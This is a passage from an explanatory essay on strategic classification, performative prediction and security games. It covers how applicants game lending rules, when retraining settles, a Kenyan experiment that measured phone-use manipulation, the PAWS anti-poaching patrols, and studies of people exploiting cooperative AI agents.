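A high cut-off can discourage improvement too. In the model by Xie and colleagues, unqualified people either cheat, and may get caught, or try to improve, and may fail. If the chance that an attempt to improve succeeds and the chance of catching a cheat add up to at least 100%, the share who cheat rises steadily with the cut-off. When the cut-off is low, nearly everyone gets in, so cheating only adds the risk of detection. When it is very high, honest work loses its advantage because neither it nor cheating helps much. The model doesn't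 let people give up, as many would if the cut-off were very high.

Institutions also respond to people. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* models a population of lenders with low, medium or high cut-offs and a population of borrowers. Good borrowers choose whether to make extra effort, bad ones choose between faking and improving, and successful strategies spread. In the basic version, lenders tend to become strict and borrowers have to do a lot to satisfy them. Better detection of fakes reduces this burden, as does *recourse*, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get accepted. Recourse can lead many of them to improve even when detection is imperfect.

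When strict lenders offer recourse, lenders and borrowers can get into a cycle. Lenders relax, more borrowers fake, lenders become strict again, and borrowers go back to improving. A bank that tests a rule for a year may see only part of this cycle. Lenders who adjust faster don't necessarily do better, because faster retraining can leave most unqualified borrowers faking. The model has three cut-offs and two choices for each type of borrower, so it is better evidence that such cycles are possible than that real lending markets go through them.

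### Retraining and the rules it settles on

Many organisations deploy a rule, collect new data and retrain, without trying to predict the response. Suppose the bank in the first example, where all changes are gaming and everyone pays 0.1 per point, starts with a cut-off of 50. It finds 110 people at exactly 50, of whom only 10 repay, and raises the cut-off to 51. People then climb to 51, where 20 of 110 repay, so the bank raises the cut-off again. After five increases the cut-off is 55, and 60 of the 110 people there repay. Refusing them would cause more mistakes than accepting them, so the bank stops.

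Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a rule like this *performatively stable*. It is the best rule for the data that it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The cut-off of 60 is *performatively optimal*, because it gives the best results of any rule when the bank judges each rule on the data that rule produces. If $\theta$ stands for the rule's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once it is in use, and $\ell$ for the loss from mistakes, then

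$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The first formula holds the data fixed while the bank compares rules, whereas the second lets the data change with each rule. The optimal rule is the leader's best policy in a Stackelberg game. With a cut-off of 55, the bank still accepts 50 people who won't repay, and it can't learn from its data that a cut-off of 60 would exclude them.

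A bank that starts at 58 will also stay there if it changes its cut-off only when doing so would reduce its mistakes. The same is true of every cut-off from 55 to 60, and these cut-offs are the Nash equilibria. Milli and colleagues prove that such equilibria form a range with the leader's best cut-off at the top, and they count the lower burden on honest people as a reason to prefer the lower cut-offs. Deserving applicants spend 15 when the cut-off is 55, compared with 55 when it is 60.

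The optimal rule isn't always the tougher or more truthful one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same example works for a loan. Suppose that 70% of one kind of borrower default when the bank forecasts a 50% default rate. A higher forecast raises their interest rate, so each point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate. (A second kind of borrower is the mirror image, with 30% defaulting.) If the bank forecasts 70%, 74% default. If it then retrains its model and forecasts 74%, 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75%, which matches the actual default rate.

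The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83.3%, although only 76.7% then default. The bank has pushed borrowers towards default, which makes them easier to predict, and this improves accuracy by more than exaggerating the risk reduces it. The forecast is optimal only for the loss the designer chose to measure, which falls from 0.188 to 0.183 even though more people of this kind fail to repay.

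#### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from its best setting, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the rule or the data. If people react weakly enough to a small change in the rule, compared with how firmly the data determine the best rule, each round of retraining changes the rule by less than the round before. In the loan example, the distance to the stable forecast falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

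If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts traffic on it and fill it when the app predicts it will be clear. An app that always predicts what it last observed will be wrong every day. The condition also requires a loss that curves smoothly. A count of mistakes doesn't curve smoothly, so the condition doesn't cover the bank's cut-off. Retraining the cut-off settled anyway, so the condition isn't always needed.

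Under similar assumptions, a stable rule lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of an optimal one, where $L$ measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. If people hardly respond, an organisation that only retrains will lose little. If they respond strongly, the stable rule may be poor, and it is hard to know how poor. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a designer can check that a rule is stable from the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other rule would produce.

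Later work relaxes the condition for convergence. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable rule faster and for a wider class of problems. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers cases where only part of the data responds to the rule. If half the data never responds, the other half can react up to twice as strongly before the convergence guarantee fails.

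### Costs, people and moves that the model leaves out

The leader needs to know what people can change, what each change costs them, and that they will respond accurately. If the bank is wrong about the costs, it will set the wrong cut-off. If each point costs 0.05, applicants can buy 20 points, and the cut-off of 60 lets in everyone who starts at 40 or above. If each point costs 0.2, they can buy only five, and the same cut-off shuts out the 50 deserving people who start between 50 and 54. Some researchers have tried to estimate such costs, including in the Kenyan trial.

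Many people don't respond at all. Suppose that only a share $r$ of applicants know about the cut-off and are willing to buy points. A cut-off of 50 then makes $100r$ mistakes by accepting undeserving people who buy enough points to reach it. A cut-off of 60 makes $100(1-r)$ mistakes by rejecting deserving people who don't buy points. The higher cut-off is better only if more than half of the applicants respond, so a bank that expects everyone to best-respond when most people ignore the rule will make more mistakes than one that anticipates no response.

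People may also learn over time how to respond to a rule. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance writers who swapped advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations, and suggest that an institution could start with the ordinary cut-off and raise it gradually as people learn. This seems sensible for the bank, which would refuse 100 good borrowers on the first day if it started with the higher cut-off.

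Researchers have begun to build more realistic behaviour into the models. Lenders and borrowers in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* shift over many rounds towards whatever has been working, rather than calculating a best response. Applicants in the model by Xie and colleagues can't foresee their final score, and a student who hires someone to sit an exam pays a flat fee, however many marks he gains. Models of imperfect rationality from security research go further in describing how people's choices depart from best responses.

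Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, drop the assumption that people know the rule. Their applicants start with the full list of fairness constraints the institution might use, such as equal acceptance rates for two groups, but don't know which one it uses. They assign a probability to each constraint, change their files accordingly, and revise the probabilities after each decision. Lv and colleagues prove that these beliefs converge to the constraint in force.

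Leaving an action out of the model does more damage than getting a number wrong. If a broker sells forged files with any score for a flat fee of 0.3, all 500 undeserving applicants can get past the cut-off of 60. So can deserving applicants in the low 50s, for whom buying a file is cheaper than earning the points. No cut-off keeps out applicants with forged files, and a higher one leads more deserving applicants to buy them.

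Retraining doesn't help either. If the bank had settled on a cut-off of 55, it would now find 560 people at exactly 55, of whom only 60 repay, and would raise the cut-off to 56. Everyone below the new cut-off would then raise their score to 56. After 44 rounds the cut-off would reach 99, with all 1,000 applicants at that score and half of them unable to repay.

The approach by Perdomo and colleagues has an advantage over the model by Hardt and colleagues because it doesn't need a list of features or costs. But it explicitly assumes that the same rule produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it. That assumption fails here, because a cut-off of 55 produced one population before the broker opened and a very different one afterwards.

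Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask what a designer can learn from data collected before deployment. If she knows how the rule will change the data, for example from a fixed formula for how each decision changes the chance of repayment, she can correct for it, and every learnable problem stays learnable after deployment. They also allow for a formula that is only roughly known. But they prove that learning is impossible if the change can be anything. A bank facing a broker that nobody has imagined is closer to this last case.

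*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) offers a compromise in which the bank retrains each round against the worst case among all populations within a certain distance of the one observed. Distance here means roughly how far the average file would have to move. This protects the bank against responses that differ somewhat from those it has seen, without requiring a list of the tricks behind them. Choosing the distance is difficult. When the bank first moves to a cut-off of 60, ordinary climbing raises the average score by about half a point, and the broker then raises it by almost 18 more. To prepare for a shift of that size, the bank has to allow for half its applicants having scores they never earned, and it would do better to judge them by something the broker can't sell.

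## Measuring how people respond before choosing the rule

A bank that wants to judge applicants by things a broker can't sell cheaply must first know how easily people can change each thing it records. One way to find out is to pay them to change it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this in the Kenyan phone-app experiment, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They measured how much people changed a single habit, such as making calls, when paid to do so, and used the measurements to choose decision rules. They then tested the rules on people who could earn money by gaming them. They know of no earlier study that deployed such rules against real manipulation. Their study has circulated since 2018 under several titles, including *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*.

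### How far people move

The rules in the study are linear. A score is a constant $\alpha$ plus each recorded behaviour multiplied by a weight, and it sets an amount, such as the size of a loan, rather than a yes or no. Let $x$ be what a person would do with nothing at stake, $x'$ what she does in response to the rule, and $\beta$ the list of weights. She chooses $x'$ to maximise

$$\alpha + \beta^\top x' - \tfrac{1}{2}(x'-x)^\top C\,(x'-x).$$

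The first two terms are her score and the last is her manipulation cost. The cost is quadratic, so each further step away from her natural behaviour costs more than the one before. The matrix $C$ contains a cost for each behaviour, and it can also record that changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. She stops when one more step would cost as much as it earns. At that point $\beta = C(x'-x)$, so

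$$x' = x + C^{-1}\beta.$$

Suppose a single behaviour has a weight of 2, and half the applicants have a cost of 1 and the other half a cost of 4. Applicants with a cost of 1 move by 2, which raises their scores by 4. Those with a cost of 4 move by 0.5, which raises their scores by 1. The bank can remove the average rise of 2.5 by lowering $\alpha$, but half the scores will still be 1.5 too high and the other half 1.5 too low.

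If everyone had a cost of 1, every score would rise by 4, and the bank could correct them all by subtracting 4. People would still waste effort, but the bank's accuracy wouldn't suffer. The bank loses accuracy because some people can manipulate their scores more easily than others.

The bank doesn't know who has which cost, so it can't correct each score separately, but it can reduce the weight. Suppose the right score is $2x$, and that $x$ has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to cost. With a weight of $b$ and the best constant, the average squared error is

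$$(2-b)^2 + \left(\tfrac{3}{8}b^2\right)^2.$$

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to natural behaviour, and the second is the error from unequal manipulation. A regression on old files would give a weight of 2, which produces an error of 2.25 once people respond. The best weight is 4/3, which reduces the error to 0.89.

Unequal ability to manipulate scores can also help the bank. If the people who deserve high scores also find it easiest to raise them, the bank can learn something about them from their manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate this case in an online appendix. Ordinary regression's squared error fell from 24.6 on the training data to 20.5 after people responded, while a rule designed to anticipate the response had an error of 10.4. When deserving people found manipulation harder, the errors after people responded were 80.1 for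 regression and 29.5 for the other rule.

### A simulation of the damage

The main simulation has 10,000 people and three behaviours. The right decision depends almost entirely on the first behaviour, which is also the easiest to change. A random half of the people can change any of the behaviours with a tenth of the effort the others need. The designer knows how this effort is distributed across the population but not how much any particular person needs.

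| Rule | Squared error in training | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once on the latest data | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice on the latest data | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times on all data so far | 7.98 | 7.19 |
| Rule that anticipates the response | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Most of the 4,198 comes from the formula for how people respond. Regression gives the first behaviour a weight of about 3, and the cost of changing that behaviour is 1 for some people and 0.1 for others, so their scores rise by about 9 and 90 respectively. Even if the designer subtracted the average rise, errors of about 40 would remain, which is more than 1,600 when squared.

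Retraining on the latest data makes the rule alternate between two versions. After the first round, manipulation has made the first behaviour nearly useless as a predictor, so the retrained rule drops it and puts large weights on the other two. People then manipulate those two and leave the first one alone. The first behaviour looks reliable again in the new data, so the next retraining restores the original rule. In every round, the rule predicts well on the data used to train it.

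The anticipating rule, which Björkegren and colleagues call *strategy-robust*, lowers the weight on the first behaviour to 0.29 and gives a weight of 0.50 to the second, which tends to rise and fall with the first but is twice as hard to change. The rule does worse than regression on the training data but much better once people respond.

An error of 6.86 is still large. The simulation's settings imply that giving everyone the same decision would have an error of about 10, so the anticipating rule recovers only about a third of the accuracy that the training data seemed to offer. Retraining on all the data so far ends up nearly as good, at 7.19, but only after two rounds with errors in the thousands. A designer who can tolerate two such rounds may therefore not need to anticipate how people will respond. The simulation also assumes that people respond exactly as the formula predicts and that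 the designer knows the true spread of costs, which in practice she would have to measure.

### Paying people to change their phone use

In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan. Lenders often base these loans on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they offered rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and used an app to record more than 1,000 features of their calls, texts, battery use and other habits. Each week the app offered every participant a "challenge".

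In the weeks used to measure costs, a challenge paid participants for one behaviour. It might offer 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money for a behaviour instead. In control weeks, participants received a fixed sum whatever they did. Because the offers were random, heavy callers were no more likely than others to get a generous offer for calls, so differences in behaviour between offers can be attributed to the offers. If an extra payment of $\beta$ per action raises the number of actions by $d$ on average, the cost is $\beta/d$.

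The estimated cost of changing behaviour was 0.035 for sending texts, so offering people one more cent per text brings about 29 more texts a week. For outgoing calls the cost was 0.48, so one more cent per call brings only about two more calls. Incoming calls, which depend on other people, cost more than twice as much to change as outgoing ones. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Self-described technical skill explained little of this difference, since people who called themselves skilled found it only 9% easier.

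Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, though people responded less to deductions than to rewards. The model fitted less well where one behaviour affected another. Paying people for missed incoming calls, for instance, also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The researchers could not estimate most of these side effects precisely enough to use, so they set them all to zero.

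### Rewards for looking like someone else

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent. Half of the challenges, chosen at random, used a standard rule, and the other half used one that anticipated how people would respond. The standard rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors but ignores how easily people can change the ones it keeps. Only some participants saw the rule's weights and had a calculator that showed what they would earn.

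For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 for each text received, and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The anticipating rule still paid 0.542 cents for each outgoing call but cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107. It also replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that is somewhat harder to manipulate.

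The table shows the gap between what a participant earned and what her true characteristics should have earned her, measured as root mean squared error and averaged over all the characteristics tested. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Standard rule | Anticipating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants not shown the weights | $3.78 (0.08) | $3.71 (0.07) |
| Participants shown the weights | $4.64 (0.17) | $4.13 (0.13) |

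When the weights were disclosed, the anticipating rules were more accurate by $0.51, or 11%. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was $0.19, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495). The difference between the secret rules was also too small to rule out chance.

Disclosing the standard rule made it 23% less accurate than when it was secret (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed anticipating rule was only 9.3% less accurate than the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points), and about 11% less accurate than its own secret version.

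These averages probably overstate what a designer would gain on a typical problem. According to their appendix, Björkegren and colleagues chose characteristics partly because the standard and anticipating rules for them differed enough, a criterion missing from their preregistered plan. Phone use was also a weak predictor of these characteristics. The goal in the intelligence challenge was to pay 1,000 shillings to people with above-average test results and nothing to the rest. Paying everyone 500 shillings would have had an error of exactly $5.00, and the standard rule's expected error was $4.97 even before anyone manipulated it. The experiment can show which rule loses less accuracy to manipulation, but a lender would also want to know whether either rule is worth using.

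#### Does a designer need the experiment?

The cost model predicted that the standard rules would have an average error of $7.78 once people saw the weights, much higher than the actual $4.64. For the anticipating rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to manipulate, and that it may not need precise cost estimates.

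If so, a simpler method might do nearly as well. A designer could drop the half of the behaviours that are easiest to change and run an ordinary LASSO on the rest. For a disclosed income rule, the cost model predicts an error of $3.60 with this method, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the anticipating one. For intelligence, it predicts no gain from dropping behaviours. However, the same model's predictions for the standard rules were far off, and the designer still has to know which behaviours are easy to change.

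Guesses may be enough for a rough answer. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 experts and online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guessed costs correlated only 0.30 with the measured ones. A rule trained on the guesses still achieved most of the predicted improvement for income, with a predicted error of $3.64, but again made no difference for intelligence. A bank could start with such guesses and spend its experimental budget on the behaviours that the rule would weight most heavily.

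### What the measured costs leave out

One advantage of the experiment is that the researchers had to list only the features, not every way people might change them. One online worker pointed out that someone paid by the second for phone calls could ring a friend and leave the line open all day. If participants had done this, the app would have recorded longer calls and the estimated cost would have been lower, even if the researchers never learned why. The measured cost therefore covers every trick that participants thought of and used that week.

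The experiment doesn't cover tricks that people find later. If somebody writes a program that sends texts automatically, texting takes less effort for everyone who installs it, and a rule based on the old level of effort gives texts too much weight. The experiment also measured one behaviour at a time. A participant who lends her phone to a well-paid cousin changes hundreds of features at once, and rewarding participants for extra texts would not show how easily she could do that.

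Participants had little reason to be so inventive. They could earn at most about $10 a week, and the average payout under the disclosed rules was about $3.50 to $4. That was close to the average Kenyan digital loan of about $4.80, so the stakes were realistic for an ordinary borrower. But everyone got a new challenge each week, so nobody had months to study one rule and sell what they learned. The final stage lasted only eight weeks, one of which the researchers lost to a server failure. Payment also depended only on the app's data, so participants couldn't earn more by persuading an official or forging a payslip.

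Real digital lenders have met more determined people. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for several months and used 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. He had in effect become 30 applicants, and a model in which each person adjusts her own behaviour doesn't account for that. The experiment is good evidence of how ordinary phone users first react to a rule, but it can't show how much a lender would lose to a few people like him.

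### Keeping the rule secret

The fraudster worked out the lender's secret rule, but the Kenyan participants had less time to do so. When participants couldn't see the weights, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. The secret standard rule had an error of $3.78, not much worse than the $3.66 expected if nobody had responded.

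A designer who cared only about accuracy would therefore use the anticipating rule and keep it secret. It did at least as well as the standard rule while secret, and if the weights leaked, its error would be about $4.13, compared with $4.64 for the standard rule. If nobody responded, its error would be only 8 cents higher than the standard rule's, by the model's estimate.

The 23% loss from disclosure is less certain than the main results suggest. The appendix to Björkegren and colleagues' paper repeats the comparison using only people who had never been rewarded for the behaviours in the rule they faced. In that group, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure seemed to help. The secret rule's figure has a standard error of $0.45, so this reversal may well be chance.

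In theory, the effect of secrecy depends on what people believe about the rule. Björkegren and colleagues' model predicts the same average behaviour under secrecy as under disclosure if people's guesses about the weights are right on average and they don't mind risk. People who dislike risk manipulate less when they are unsure that it will help them, so a designer could protect a rule by making it harder to understand, but then honest applicants can't understand it either. The European Union's data protection law also requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

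Ghalme, Nair and others studied rules that people can't fully see in *Strategic classification in the dark* (2021). The one-behaviour example shows why a partly kept secret can be worse than either full secrecy or full disclosure. Suppose that the weight is 2 and everyone has a cost of 1, but only a share $s$ of applicants have learned the rule, perhaps from a broker. Their scores rise by 4 and nobody else's change. After the bank subtracts the average rise, the average squared error from manipulation is

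$$16\,s(1-s).$$

This error is zero if no applicants know the rule or if all of them do, and it peaks at 4 when half know. When only a few know, the bank can reduce the error by publishing the rule and subtracting 4 from every score, but this increases the burden on honest applicants.

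## Predicting human adversaries who are not perfectly rational

The Kenyan participants who saw a standard rule's weights did much less damage than the cost model had predicted. People often exploit a policy less thoroughly than a perfect opponent would, so a designer who prepares for a perfect opponent may guard against rare attacks and leave the policy more vulnerable to common ones.

In *Comparing Agents' Success against People in Security Domains*, Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2011) found that a theoretically optimal patrol can do badly against people. Participants played intruders trying to get through a fence patrolled by simulated robots. At each step, the robots either all carried on or all turned round, with a fixed probability. The intruder watched them for a while, then chose a section of fence, which took several steps to get through. The *maximin* patrol makes the chance of detection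 at the weakest section as high as possible, which is provably the best choice against an intruder who knows the whole policy. In one of the two settings, it did worst against people, with an expected detection rate of 40%. The best patrol in that setting, which assumed that intruders could only roughly locate the weakest section, had an expected rate of 63%. In the other setting, a compromise between maximin and a fully predictable patrol did best. However, the participants had watched the robots for only a few steps, and an intruder with a month to watch would know much more.

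A plan fitted to people's mistakes has the opposite weakness. In the building with two doors, the owner loses 10 through door A or 5 through door B if the guard is at the other one, and guarding A two thirds of the time holds the average loss to 10/3. Suppose his records show that intruders try A nine times in ten. If the guard stands at A with probability $p$, he expects to lose

$$0.9 \times 10(1-p) + 0.1 \times 5p = 9 - 8.5p,$$

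which is lowest when she always stands at A. His loss falls to 0.5 a night until intruders notice that nobody guards B, and then rises to 5. Over 30 nights with one attempt each, the cautious mix costs him 100 on average. The fitted plan is cheaper only if the intruders take at least 12 nights to notice.

### A random schedule and a list of targets

Researchers study such contests as *security games*. A defender with too few guards for all her targets commits to a random schedule. The attacker knows how often each target has a guard, but not where the guards will be today, and he chooses one target. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) lists practical uses, including dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

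Let $x_i$ be the chance that target $i$ has a guard, $R_i$ the attacker's reward if it has none, and $P_i$ his payoff if he gets caught, which is negative. His expected payoff from target $i$ is

$$U_i = (1-x_i)R_i + x_iP_i.$$

A perfect attacker always chooses the target with the highest $U_i$. The *quantal response* model assumes instead that people choose better targets more often but not always:

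$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the attacker chooses target $i$, and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive he is to differences in payoff. Suppose one ranger protects three places where a poacher might set a snare, and the poacher's payoff is −1 if he gets caught at any of them.

| Place | Reward | Chance of a ranger | Expected payoff | Chosen if λ = 0 | Chosen if λ = 1 | Chosen if λ = 5 |
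|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterhole | 9 | 60% | 3 | 33% | 67% | 99% |
| River bank | 4 | 40% | 2 | 33% | 24% | 1% |
| Roadside | 1 | 0% | 1 | 33% | 9% | under 0.1% |

If $\lambda$ is 0, the poacher chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches a perfect attacker. If $\lambda$ is 1, he becomes about 2.7 times as likely to choose a place for each extra point of expected payoff it offers. The defender can calculate these probabilities for any schedule and choose the one that gives her the best average result. She then protects the roadside only enough to account for the one poacher in eleven who would go there.

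People may not multiply rewards by probabilities at all. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe a version in which the attacker adds up whatever he notices about a target, with a weight on each item:

$$S_i = w_1x_i + w_2R_i + w_3P_i.$$

This *subjective utility* replaces $\lambda U_i$ in the quantal response formula. The defender chooses the weights that make the recorded attacks most probable. For example, a poacher who cares about big rewards and hardly thinks about rangers would have a large $w_2$ and a $w_1$ only slightly below zero.

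### Learning from what worked

Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, fitted this version to the choices of 48 people in a poaching game and got a weight of +2.876 on the chance of a ranger, which would mean that rangers attract poachers. In fact, the players avoided heavily guarded places but were willing to attack moderately guarded ones, and a straight-line formula could not represent both. Kar and colleagues prove that if this weight is positive, the best schedule under the model has no randomness, so some places never have a ranger and poachers always succeed there.

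They corrected it by letting people misjudge probabilities. In one of their examples, players treat a 25% chance of meeting a ranger as about 14%, and a 75% chance as about 97%. This is the reverse of *prospect theory*, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, in which people exaggerate small probabilities. With this change, the model fitted the poaching data better, and the weight on rangers became negative, as one would expect.

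Their model, SHARP, also allows for experience. It describes each place by its chance of a ranger, number of animals, penalty and distance from the poacher's starting point. If attacks on places of a given description succeeded $s$ times and failed $f$ times in a round, their vulnerability in that round is

$$V = \frac{s-f}{s+f}.$$

The average of $V$ over all rounds so far is the attractiveness $A$. SHARP then adjusts the subjective utility to

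$$(1-dA)\,\big[w_1\,g(x)+w_4D\big] + (1+dA)\,\big[w_2\phi+w_3P\big],$$

where $g(x)$ is the misjudged chance of a ranger, $D$ the distance, $\phi$ the number of animals and $P$ the penalty. After a success, the rangers and the walk matter less to the poacher and the animals matter more. The number $d$ controls how far the defender trusts this adjustment. In a game of five rounds it is 1/4 after the first, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. For descriptions that no player has faced yet, SHARP borrows the vulnerability of the five most similar ones.

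In the example by Kar and colleagues, a place has two animals and a 25% chance of a ranger. After every attack there succeeds in the first round, its score rises from about −0.3 to more than 0.8. That makes it roughly three times as likely to be attacked next time, compared with a place whose score hasn't changed.

The weights were fitted to data and may not describe how poachers think. For example, both the penalty and its weight are negative, so the formula makes a place more attractive when the penalty for getting caught there is harsher.

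### Five rounds with the same poachers

To compare the models, Kar and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to play poachers hunting hippos in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. Players saw the reward, penalty and chance of a ranger for every cell, and each chose one cell for a snare. A separate group played against each model for five rounds, which took 2.3 weeks on average. Every group faced the maximin schedule in the first round because the defender had no data yet. Between rounds, the defender refitted her model to the group's choices and drew up a new schedule. About 38 people per group finished all five rounds, and they were paid $7.60 on average.

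The players learned from experience. After a successful attack, 75% of players chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failed attack.

In the second round, all the fitted models except SHARP did worse than keeping the maximin schedule. On one map, the subjective-utility model with misjudged probabilities gave the defender an average score of −5.26, while maximin scored −0.18 and SHARP −0.10. On a second map, the same model recovered later, but its total score did not pass maximin's until the fifth round. None of the other older models caught up with maximin on either map within five rounds. Over the five rounds, SHARP beat all its rivals on both maps and on two more with randomly scattered animals.

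Kar and colleagues blame the early losses on too little variety in the data. The first schedule had shown players only a narrow range of guard levels, so the models had to predict how people would respond to levels missing from the data. Recruiting a thousand more players for the same schedule wouldn't have helped. The delay matters because a round lasts weeks or months in a real park, and the animals lost while the model improves may be irreplaceable.

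The experiment supports the idea that people learn from success and failure over several rounds, and it also supports caution when data are scarce. SHARP's advantage over maximin in that second round was only 0.08, whereas the less cautious model lost more than 5 points. The players were paid volunteers who each made five choices and had little reason to share what they had learned. A gang of poachers that has worked in one park for years may learn faster, or set a few snares where it wants the rangers to look.

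### Patrols in real parks

The main field use of this research is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, which predicts where poachers will set snares and plans patrols to find them. According to *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the first version, in 2014, used the subjective-utility model, in the variant that did worst in the five-round contest. A later behavioural model, which also allowed for snares that rangers miss, proved brittle in practice. By 2017 researchers had found that a collection of decision trees was more accurate. The trees predict poaching from features of the landscape and past patrols, without describing how a poacher decides.

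*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the first field test, a month of patrols in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, had no control group and was inconclusive. The second test compared areas of high and low predicted risk in the same park, but only 9% of the areas were high-risk. The PAWS team's 2020 summary, *AI for Social Impact*, reports that this test covered 27 areas over eight months, but Kong and colleagues report that it lasted five months. Xu and colleagues then ran larger tests with three levels of risk in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Rangers found signs of poaching in 38 one-kilometre squares at Murchison Falls and removed over 1,000 snares in one month at Srepok.

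Each snare they removed may have saved an animal. But the total alone doesn't show how many snares the same rangers would have found that month by following their own judgment. The records used to train and check the predictions also have large gaps. Srepok has 72 rangers for 4,300 square kilometres. Its six years of data contain 43,269 entries, each for one square in one season, and only 155 of them record poaching. Rangers may have missed snares in many of the others.

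Kong and colleagues cite earlier findings that more patrols in a square reduce poaching there but push it into neighbouring squares. So finding more snares in high-risk squares confirms that PAWS ranks squares sensibly, but it doesn't show that fewer animals die across the park. A better test would randomly assign large regions to PAWS or ordinary patrols and count the animals over several years. The regions would need to be far enough apart that poachers couldn't move from one to another.

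Xu and colleagues also claim that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it in the field. They scored two patrol plans with a formula that penalises uncertain predictions, but they had chosen one of the plans to maximise that same formula, so it was almost certain to score higher.

In 2020, Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* reported that PAWS had become part of SMART, the software rangers use to record their patrols. More than 800 protected areas were using SMART by then, though not all of them necessarily follow PAWS's predictions.

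The latest version, by Kong and colleagues, estimates separately whether poachers are active in a square and whether a patrol would notice, and it lets the risk in one square depend on neighbouring squares. On a standard measure of accuracy for rare events, it improved on earlier methods by 7.0% at Murchison Falls and 10.2% at Queen Elizabeth. It learns only from the previous three years, because changes in staffing, prices and land use make older records poor predictors. The test data end in 2021 for one park and 2016 for the other, and field pilots are planned but have not yet been run. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), which plans patrols to withstand prediction errors, also relies on synthetic and historical data. Old records can show how well a model predicts poachers' response to past patrols, but not how poachers would respond to the patrols it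 recommends.

### Would people treat a machine like a person?

Many models of human behaviour come from games between people, and would mislead a designer if those findings didn't carry over to machines. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people treat machines differently, using nine experiments in which people played games of cooperation with another person or an AI agent. Participants cooperated less with the AI than with a person and were more willing to take advantage of its cooperation. Distrust alone does not explain this, because they expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person.

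The tendency to exploit cooperative machines more than cooperative people varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found it in American participants, while Japanese participants treated the two much alike. Guilt seems to be part of the reason, because Americans felt less guilty after exploiting a machine than after exploiting a person, whereas Japanese participants felt about the same. A company that fits a model to customers in Tokyo may therefore underestimate how many in Chicago will take advantage of a generous refund policy. The study used short games with small stakes, so it measured how willing people are to exploit a machine, not how good they become at it.

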